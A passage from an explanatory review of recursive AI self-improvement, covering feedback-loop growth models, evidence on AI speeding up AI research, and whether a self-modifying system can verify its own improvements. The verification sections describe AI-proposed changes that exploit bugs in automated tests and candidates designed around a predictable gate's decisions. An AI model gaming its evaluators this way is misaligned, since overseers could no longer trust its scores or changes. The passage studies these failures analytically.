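The equation also treats β as constant, whereas Arthur and Polak's circuit program went through long quiet periods followed by bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar bursts in AI, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two parts each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one. If it makes that part 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency has nearly doubled, but hardly any further gain is possible until someone improves the other part.

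Sceptics can argue that λ is low or that β is high. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more loss and repetition, which amounts to a low λ. It also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which implies a high β.

### Harder ideas, faster progress

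The best-known evidence on β is from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that research productivity had fallen in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, where he argues that growing difficulty, bottlenecks and physical limits make an intelligence explosion unlikely.

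But falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, while growth fades only if β is above λ. When technology grows at a steady rate, one can estimate the ratio of the two:

λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

The return to research is the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of research effort. Over about 40 years, chip density doubled around 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the return was about 5. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though chips are the clearest example of ideas getting harder to find. It didn't, because denser chips don't supply proportionally more engineers. AI differs from earlier technologies to the extent that better software does supply more or better researchers.

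Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of winning, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to one. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially in its odds of winning against a fixed opponent, and it isn't clear which scale is the natural one. This greatly weakens the argument, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration.

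### How strong is the loop now?

AI systems do not yet replace researchers one for one, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. As in the workshop of cutters, lathes and motors, the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their values are:

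- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown.

The third value would have to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, hence their threshold of 15% more research productivity per index point. This means doubling efficiency has to make AI systems useful enough to double total research effort.

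They estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, so the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6.

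Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In an early 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Research also speeds up by less than its engineers do, because it needs other inputs.

Other plausible changes make the loop look stronger. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from threefold to tenfold a year:

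| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would already be enough. The last row matters because research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If laboratories are putting in much more effort for the same progress, the return to research is lower than it looks.

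Two of the paper's nine authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a METR note, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam's more pessimistic figure, a loop five to ten times too weak, comes from the same model. The survey's lower productivity gains give a similar result, since 2% to 4% per point is about 3.5 to 7 times below the threshold. Naam also argues that progress shows sharply diminishing returns and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. This is good evidence that the present pace depends on outside inputs, but weaker evidence about the future, because a strengthening loop could pass the threshold after years far below it. Naam says that he could well be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economist Noah Smith, who published the article,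 remains agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions.

The loop could also be strong enough for some abilities and too weak for others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. If AI became much better at optimising code but not at running a factory, algorithmic efficiency could grow faster without a matching rise in economic output. They expect a narrow acceleration first, in fields such as software and mathematics, where a machine can check the results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he accepts that current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

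### When there are more ideas than experiments

The labour explosion depends on researchers being able to turn ideas into progress without more computing power for experiments. In the example of the inventors limited to 500 tests a round, extra ideas only lengthened the queue for testing. AI researchers face a similar limit. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

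How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace testing. A careful researcher might get as much from ten well-chosen experiments as a careless one gets from 100. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each input is nearly useless without more of the other. If s is this elasticity, and the two inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, a common formula is

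research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/s

When s is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of labour times computing. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and computing power for experiments stays the same:

| Increase in labour | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
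| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If s is 0.5, no number of AI researchers can more than double the research effort. Choosing better experiments could still speed up progress by increasing what researchers learn from each test.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on how leading AI companies combined labour and computing power as their relative prices changed. Labour and computing power replaced each other easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

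The two versions differ over how large an informative experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better algorithms reduce the computing each test needs, and the same hardware can run more tests. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest, each test needs more computing as the models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, was 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore show their full value only at large scale, and a laboratory that tests only on small models may discard them. A possible reply is that developers found such algorithms because they were building ever larger models. If hardware stopped growing, they might search instead for algorithms that work well on small ones.

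Cunningham and colleagues propose to answer this question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How short can the loop get?

In the equations so far, every small gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real improvements come in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold:

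- The generation times add up to a finite total, which requires them to approach zero fast enough.
- The gains add up without limit.

The rounds must shorten quickly enough and the gains must be large enough, and neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and each round multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is its present level. Capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite by any particular date, because the rounds shorten too slowly, as with the doublings that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, capability does become infinite by a particular date. So shortening the rounds matters far more for this result than increasing the gain in each one.

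Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so the improvements available to them probably run out quickly if nothing else changes.

A minimum generation time keeps capability finite but still allows extremely fast growth. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, capability becomes infinite after 48 months. If no doubling can take less than a month, capability instead doubles nine times in the first 44 months and then once a month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year. Ord expects growth to follow roughly this pattern, speeding up as machines replace people in the loop, staying exponential for a while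 at the new speed, and then levelling off.

Ord's result also limits what an elasticity can show, because it describes the loop only at present, whereas growth to infinity depends on the whole future path. A weak stretch can precede a much stronger one. Ord would therefore treat a measured elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as only limited evidence against it. Similarly, growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month would not establish that capability was heading for infinity.

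### Recursive criticality

Generation time also matters in a model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which asks whether a small improvement grows or shrinks as it passes from one generation of AI to the next. The answer depends on a ratio like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a measures how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. χ is the share of the possible gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment in the next system. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one generation to the next.

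This is closely related to the condition for a labour explosion. In that model no gains are lost, so χ is 1, a is λ and σ is β. With λ at 0.6, R is 1.5 when β is 0.4 and 0.75 when β is 0.8. The extra term, χ, accounts for selection. If a laboratory lost half of its possible gains because it rejected good changes or failed to build them into the next model, χ would be 0.5 and an R of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. People can stay in the loop without lowering χ if they evaluate and pass on AI's contributions efficiently.

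More staff or hardware speeds up progress in the basic model but does not change R. It also can't make small gains grow arbitrarily fast. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to make research better, the gain can grow by at most 50% every six months.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback in a world where progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit. The table gives the highest value that R reaches and the time it takes to get halfway and four-fifths of the way to the limit:

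| Highest R | Years to halfway | Years to four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 96 |
| about 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| about 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| about 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| about 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev chose most of the values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the second row shows that feedback can save 22 years without ever being self-amplifying. In the third, R rises barely above 1 and falls back below it before AI gets halfway, yet AI still arrives far sooner than it would without feedback. In all the simulations, growing difficulty eventually brings R below 1. A discovery that moved the limit outwards could raise R again, so there might be several bursts.

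Data from a single laboratory could also miss a self-amplifying loop. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither would amplify its gains alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. This fits Hanson's view that improvement depends on a wide community.

### What a doubling of speed shows

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main finding, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain this.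 It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

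These findings weaken part of Naam's case. Less than six weeks earlier, he had claimed in a heading of his article that there were no signs of acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that no strong diminishing returns have appeared so far.

However, a loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the speed of progress. In the workshop, a weak loop turned a 1% improvement from outside into 1.22%. In general, if outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength s multiplies the long-run growth they cause by about 1 ÷ (1 − s). A strength of 0.5 doubles the speed of progress, and a strength of 0.8 makes it five times as fast. In both cases, growth would fade if the outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues' figure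 of a little under 0.6 would make progress a bit more than twice as fast. That is close to what METR found, but both estimates are too rough for this to be much of a test.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but that doesn't settle the matter either. AI systems need computing power to do research, so a company that buys more chips can run more AI systems. Their work would then count as a contribution from AI even though it depended on an outside input. Training is only one use of those chips, so ruling out training compute leaves open how much of the speed-up came from running more AI researchers or more experiments.

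In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is about twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

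The doubling can't show whether the acceleration will compound. If the loop strengthened from 0.5 to 0.8 over the next year, progress would go from twice to five times its old speed, and the rise would look much like a runaway while it lasted. Sunehag's test could distinguish such a rise from a runaway by showing whether each further point on the index takes less work than the last. Outsiders can't yet apply the test, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

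## Can a system tell which changes to itself are improvements?

Most of the growth models in the last section assume that a laboratory keeps good changes and drops bad ones. In practice, somebody has to test each change, and every test produces some wrong results. When good changes are rare, even a small error rate means that many of the changes the laboratory keeps don't help. Some errors are impossible to remove, but what the test measures and how easily a change can pass it without being an improvement usually matter more.

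### One good change in a thousand

Suppose an AI system proposes a million changes to its own code, and one in 1,000 is an improvement. A test passes 95% of the improvements and 5% of the other changes. It therefore passes 950 improvements and 49,950 other changes, so only about 1.9% of the changes that pass are improvements. Catching every improvement would raise this share to about 2.0%, while lowering the pass rate for other changes from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

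| Proposals that help | False passes | Accepted changes that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 50% |

If improvements become ten times rarer, the test must let through a tenth as many bad changes to remain as reliable. This case best supports the strong reading of the search-space argument, because selection itself has to keep improving. The last row shows the alternative, where one in 20 of the generator's proposals is right and the original, less strict test is enough.

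False passes matter more if they do harm. Suppose each improvement adds one point to the system's quality and each false pass subtracts a tenth of a point. With 5% false passes, the system gains 950 points from the million proposals and loses 4,995, so it gets worse. With 0.1%, it gains 950 and loses about 100. Yampolskiy warns in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that bugs with no visible effect are very hard to detect and may accumulate over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.

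The obvious remedy is to test again. If every change that passes is given a second test with the same error rates, 27% of those that pass both are improvements. After a third test, the figure is 87%. A laboratory can therefore use a cheap test to rank candidate agents and keep the expensive tests for the best few. But these percentages hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If all three tests miss the same fault, the second and third do nothing to screen it out.

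Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a result about checkers that sometimes give different verdicts on the same case. If a checker is wrong at most a third of the time on every case, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. But repetition does not change which cases the checker tends to accept. If it passes a certain bad change 70% of the time, the majority of 101 runs will almost certainly pass it.

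An AI company might use a second AI model as the judge, but models can share blind spots. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) compared 26 versions of language models on predicting strings of digits. They looked at how each model's predictions departed from those of any mixture of simple programs. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. The evidence is only suggestive, because they chose this comparison after another had found no family effect, and their method may produce part of the correlation by itself.

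### Why no test can be perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, explains why better engineering can't remove these errors altogether. It treats an AI system as a program and uses a deliberately simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a program that compares the current system with a proposed replacement and always either accepts or rejects the replacement. A perfect gate would accept every replacement with a higher score and reject all others.

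Suppose that someone has built a perfect gate and that the current system scores 0. A proposer can then write a replacement that works as follows:

1. It contains a copy of the gate and instructions for printing its own code.
2. Given the input 0, it runs the gate on itself.
3. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
4. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this program, the program outputs 0 and is no better than the current system, so the gate should have rejected it. If the gate rejects it, the program outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate should have accepted it. The gate is wrong in both cases, so a perfect gate can't exist. The argument works for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others.

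Moser and colleagues also prove that no search can always find an improvement when its list of proposals contains one. This is a weaker requirement than judging every proposal correctly. They construct a list in which every entry is the current system except for one new candidate, which computes which entry the search will choose. If the search chooses the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. Otherwise it outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

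Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help if it still has to be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from writing the troublesome program, but the gate remains imperfect, and a proposer may learn to predict it from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though people also make mistakes.

These worst-case results show that every gate fails on some replacement, but not how often it fails on the replacements a real system would propose. A gate that misjudged one change in a trillion would still be excellent in practice. Engineers can also choose which errors to accept. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a false improvement but misses infinitely many real ones. The theorem matters most where the proposer can predict the gate's decisions, because a candidate designed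 around those decisions is then plausible. An AI system that has seen thousands of accepted and rejected changes might well be able to predict them.

### Rising scores, falling quality

A time limit removes the paradox. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and allows each candidate one minute per task, it can try them all and find every improvement in the score. The program that caused the paradox fails because it would have to run the whole gate within its own minute, and the gate takes longer than that. But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score, a proxy that can rise while the quality people want falls.

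Moser and colleagues construct a simple case. With ten tasks, it starts with a system that can solve all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Proxy score | Tasks it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
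| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate measures the score correctly and nobody is trying to fool it, yet the system ends up able to solve half as many tasks as before. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest using short limits for routine tests and occasionally testing with a longer limit. They leave open how fast the losses could grow if the proposer adapted to this schedule. Their example proves that a series of correct decisions can make a system worse, but not that this is common.

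Stronger optimisation pressure makes a system more likely to select changes that exploit flaws in its scoring. Suppose one change in 10,000 exploits a bug in the test and gets the top mark without doing the task. If a system keeps the best of 100 candidates, the chance that at least one of them exploits the bug is about 1%. With 10,000 candidates it is 63%. With 100,000 it is over 99.99%, so the system will almost certainly select a change that exploits the bug, unless candidates that do the task can also reach the top mark. The larger search then gives a worse result despite the higher score, and more computing power would not help.

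Moser and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which true performance got worse as optimisation pressure on a proxy score increased, even though the proxy had agreed well with true performance at first. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues called the exploitation of automated gates "now routine in practice". They give no count of how often it happens, so the claim rests on their judgement as people who work on the problem.

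### Better at chess, worse at poker

Even a test without loopholes needs a definition of "better". Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area comes with a loss in another. If one version of a system plays better chess and another plays better poker, somebody has to decide how much each game counts. A weighted average can rank the two versions, but selection will then favour the skills that were given the most weight. The difficulty is smaller for a narrow goal, such as training a model of the same ability with less computing power.

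He also says that nobody has worked out how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. How serious this is depends on the task. A weak chess player can see that a program has beaten the world champion, but a person may be unable to tell whether a research plan from a more knowledgeable system is any good. Yampolskiy also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's point that a system has no higher part to judge changes to the parts that control its self-improvement. An AI that rewrote its own test would have removed a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense, but it would still need a way to tell whether the new test was better.

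Yampolskiy also offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. It starts with a program that can't solve some problem. If the program rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its method, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. This uses "can solve" too broadly. If a program spends a year rewriting itself and afterwards solves each such problem in a minute, it has improved in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion.

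Yampolskiy also describes a limit on information, which he takes from Mahoney. Anyone who has the first version of a self-improving program and knows the number n can recreate the nth version by running the first. The shortest description of the nth version is therefore at most about log2 n bits longer than that of the first, which is about 20 bits after a million versions. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

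That conclusion leaves out computation time. The rules of chess determine the perfect move in every position, but no computer can try every possible game. Zenil and colleagues give a simpler example, a list in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the list has 1,024 entries, specifying the position of the 1 takes 10 bits, and the complete list contains all 10 from the start. A searcher who has read half the list has learned only 5.5 bits on average. So a program can discover much that its first version already implied but couldn't compute in the time available. A program that runs experiments can also take in new information, which Mahoney's calculation doesn't include.

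### If finding is harder than checking

A system that can recognise an improvement still has to find one. This problem is at issue in a dispute over an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers defends against his critics in *The Singularity*. He argues that people will build human-level AI, that somewhat more intelligent AI will follow, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The second step relies on an "extendible method" for building AI, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) objected in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no such methods exist unless P equals NP.

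Suppose a university has to fit its exams into a fixed number of time slots so that no student has two at once. Anyone can check a finished timetable quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The class NP contains the problems whose answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and the class P contains those it can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026. If they differ, and designing a better AI is as hard as the worst timetabling cases, each improvement could take exponentially more work.

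Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, replied that McDermott asks for too much. In his version, the program produced at each step must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of a given size from a class that is among the hardest in NP. An intelligence explosion requires only that a designer find designs better than the present ones, which is possible without a method that succeeds in the worst case.

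Better methods can also help with problems that remain exponentially hard. Suppose one timetabling method takes 2^n steps for n exams and a faster one takes 1.3^n. With a trillion steps, the first can handle about 40 exams and the second about 105. Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, better solutions to some classes of problem will come only from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. This doesn't follow, because a better method can solve larger problems on the same hardware. The objection is still partly right, since doubling the computer's speed adds only one exam for the first method and two or three for the second. A designer who faced problems like this would see steeply diminishing returns from faster machines.

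Chalmers relies on extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, which requires only a small extension. After that he relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods rather than extend one method indefinitely. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for the thesis, and thinks the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on whether it is true.

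A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher", who surpassed every existing teacher, could train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Supporters of an intelligence explosion have to show that designing AI is different. Even if it is, the proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long each improvement takes. As in antigonus's example, each designer could build a better one, as the thesis requires, and still take longer than its maker did.

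### Learning from one's own output

AI models can produce training data for their successors in enormous quantities, which might look like recursive self-improvement already. Zenil and colleagues argue that it isn't, because nothing in the process favours better successors over worse ones. If a new model R learns only to imitate the output of an old model Q, its average training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

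H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the new model can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the two models differ and is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible new model is an exact copy of the old one.

A model trained on a limited sample of its predecessor's output copies it imperfectly, but the errors have no tendency to be improvements. In the simplest model, each generation learns only the frequencies in N examples from the previous generation, and diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 examples per generation, 37% of the diversity remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

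Outside information can prevent this, even if its share shrinks over time. Suppose each new model is a blend of the old one and the truth. If the truth's share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the original error shrinks towards zero. If the shares fall faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, at least half of the error remains. The result depends on the total amount of correction, so a system could train mostly on its own output and keep improving.

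Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of binary digits. A program saw the first eight digits, guessed the rule, and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
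| The true digit at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's guesses agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency could not distinguish the useless loop from the good ones. The main result is hardly surprising, since two versions received true digits and the third received none. The difference between the two that received true digits is more informative, because programs that chose which digit to ask about found the rule in about five rounds on average, compared with about seven for those given random digits. Better questions therefore reduced the number of tests needed.

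Outside evaluation can come from sources other than people. The rules of Go supplied it for AlphaGo Zero, and a proof checker can do the same for mathematics, or a stopwatch for faster code. Zenil and colleagues say a system would count against their argument if it learned only from its own distribution and yet kept making discoveries and improvements that outsiders could verify, across changing fields. It would have to do this without independent evaluation or anything equivalent to building and testing explicit models.

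This condition is clear, but few real systems will ever test it. A coding agent that runs its programs to see whether they work already uses outside evaluation. The argument therefore counts against the idea that generating more data is enough by itself, but not against AI research loops that use experiments to decide what to keep. Zenil and colleagues accept that a highly autonomous system could keep improving if its experiments could prove it wrong. They expect that keeping the evaluation independent will become harder as the system takes over more of its own testing.

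### New concepts and new tests

A self-improving system may also need to change the space it searches. Lu shows how this differs from searching better, using small programs that combine eight inputs with seven logical operators. Each operator is AND, OR or XOR, and a repair agent has to find the combination that behaves as required. An agent allowed to edit all seven operators can produce 2,187 behaviours. An agent that learned only whether each attempt was right needed 1,094 tests on average. One that also received an example of what it had got wrong needed about ten, not counting the work of filtering out candidates.

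The better feedback made the search about 100 times shorter in tests, but both agents could eventually solve the same 2,187 tasks. If the agent may edit only four of the operators, it can solve 81 of them, and no search method will let it solve the other 2,106. A benchmark score can rise because a system has become better at searching or because it can reach designs it couldn't reach before, and the score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

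In Lu's experiment a person sets the permissions. *Beyond Fixed Representations*, by Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang, argues that open-ended discovery requires a system to enlarge its own search space by inventing concepts, and calls the difficulty of doing this the vocabulary gap. A useful new concept has to save more effort across many tasks than it takes to define, and make some tasks solvable for the first time. Suppose ten tasks each need a 60-bit program and a search can find programs of up to 50 bits. A concept that takes 30 bits to define and shortens each program to 40 bits reduces the total from 600 bits to 430, including the definition, and the search can now solve all ten tasks.

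Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had seen no mathematics, only pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people, would invent the concept of number and keep it for later use. In July 2026 they wrote that no current system does this. They mention a limited exception, DreamCoder, which solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions and uses these in later tasks. It works with a fixed set of tasks and a test that people supply.

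Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging new concepts the verifier gap. A drug trial may take years, but its standard of success is clear from the start. A new concept can be harder to judge because its value lies partly in questions that nobody can yet ask. Entropy, for example, proved its worth through later theories and technologies. They suggest that AI systems may need to work as human science does, by letting many researchers follow their curiosity and by preserving ideas that look useless at the time.

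Kruel's argument about luck raises the same problem, but it isn't clear how much the problem limits AI research. A system could extend its vocabulary without needing a new test, for example by introducing a definition in the middle of one proof and reusing it in later proofs while the proof checker stayed the same. Much of AI research also has fairly stable measures of success, such as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A loop that improved training efficiency might therefore run for a long time before reaching the verifier gap, whereas one that had to decide which new abilities were worth having would reach it almost immediately.

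## What do self-improving AI systems show so far?

AI systems can already improve programs, including their own code, when an automatic test can score each attempt. The best-documented systems leave the language model, the test and the goal unchanged, so their results are good evidence about how selection and memory help a search, but weaker evidence about whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

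### The common loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. A language model reads a program and some earlier results, then proposes a change. An automatic test runs the changed program and scores it. An archive stores the promising versions, and the next round starts from one or more of them. Selection depends on both the test and the rule for choosing which stored programs to change next.

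An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. As Farmer describes in *EliteTable* (2026), FunSearch kept separate populations of programs so that the search would stay diverse. Its programs built cap sets, large collections of points with no three in a line, and packed items into as few bins as possible.

The language model does a lot of selecting before testing, so the search wastes very few trials on programs that can't run. A random change to a program's text usually breaks it, whereas Farmer's own system, which uses a similar loop, got 29,959 working programs from 30,000 attempts. The model had to repair many of them first, and a working program may still be useless.

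AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the loop on larger problems, including the company's own AI infrastructure. *From AGI to ASI* lists faster methods for multiplying matrices and better circuits for production chips among its results. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's changes, so this is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. The two figures imply that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

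### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each of its 80 rounds has four steps:

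1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

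The agents' score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a form of peer review.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, wrote all the changes. The full system did better, which suggests that the agents had become better at generating changes. This makes sense, because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

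The other version had no archive and always modified the most recent agent. The full system beat this too, as one would expect if some agents are stepping stones whose value becomes clear only later. But the version without an archive also couldn't go back after a bad change, so it lacked part of the selection mechanism as well as the stepping stones. A version that always builds on the highest-scoring agent so far would test the stepping stones better. It could reject failures, but it could never pass through a temporary setback, as some of Lenski's digital organisms did on their way to EQU.

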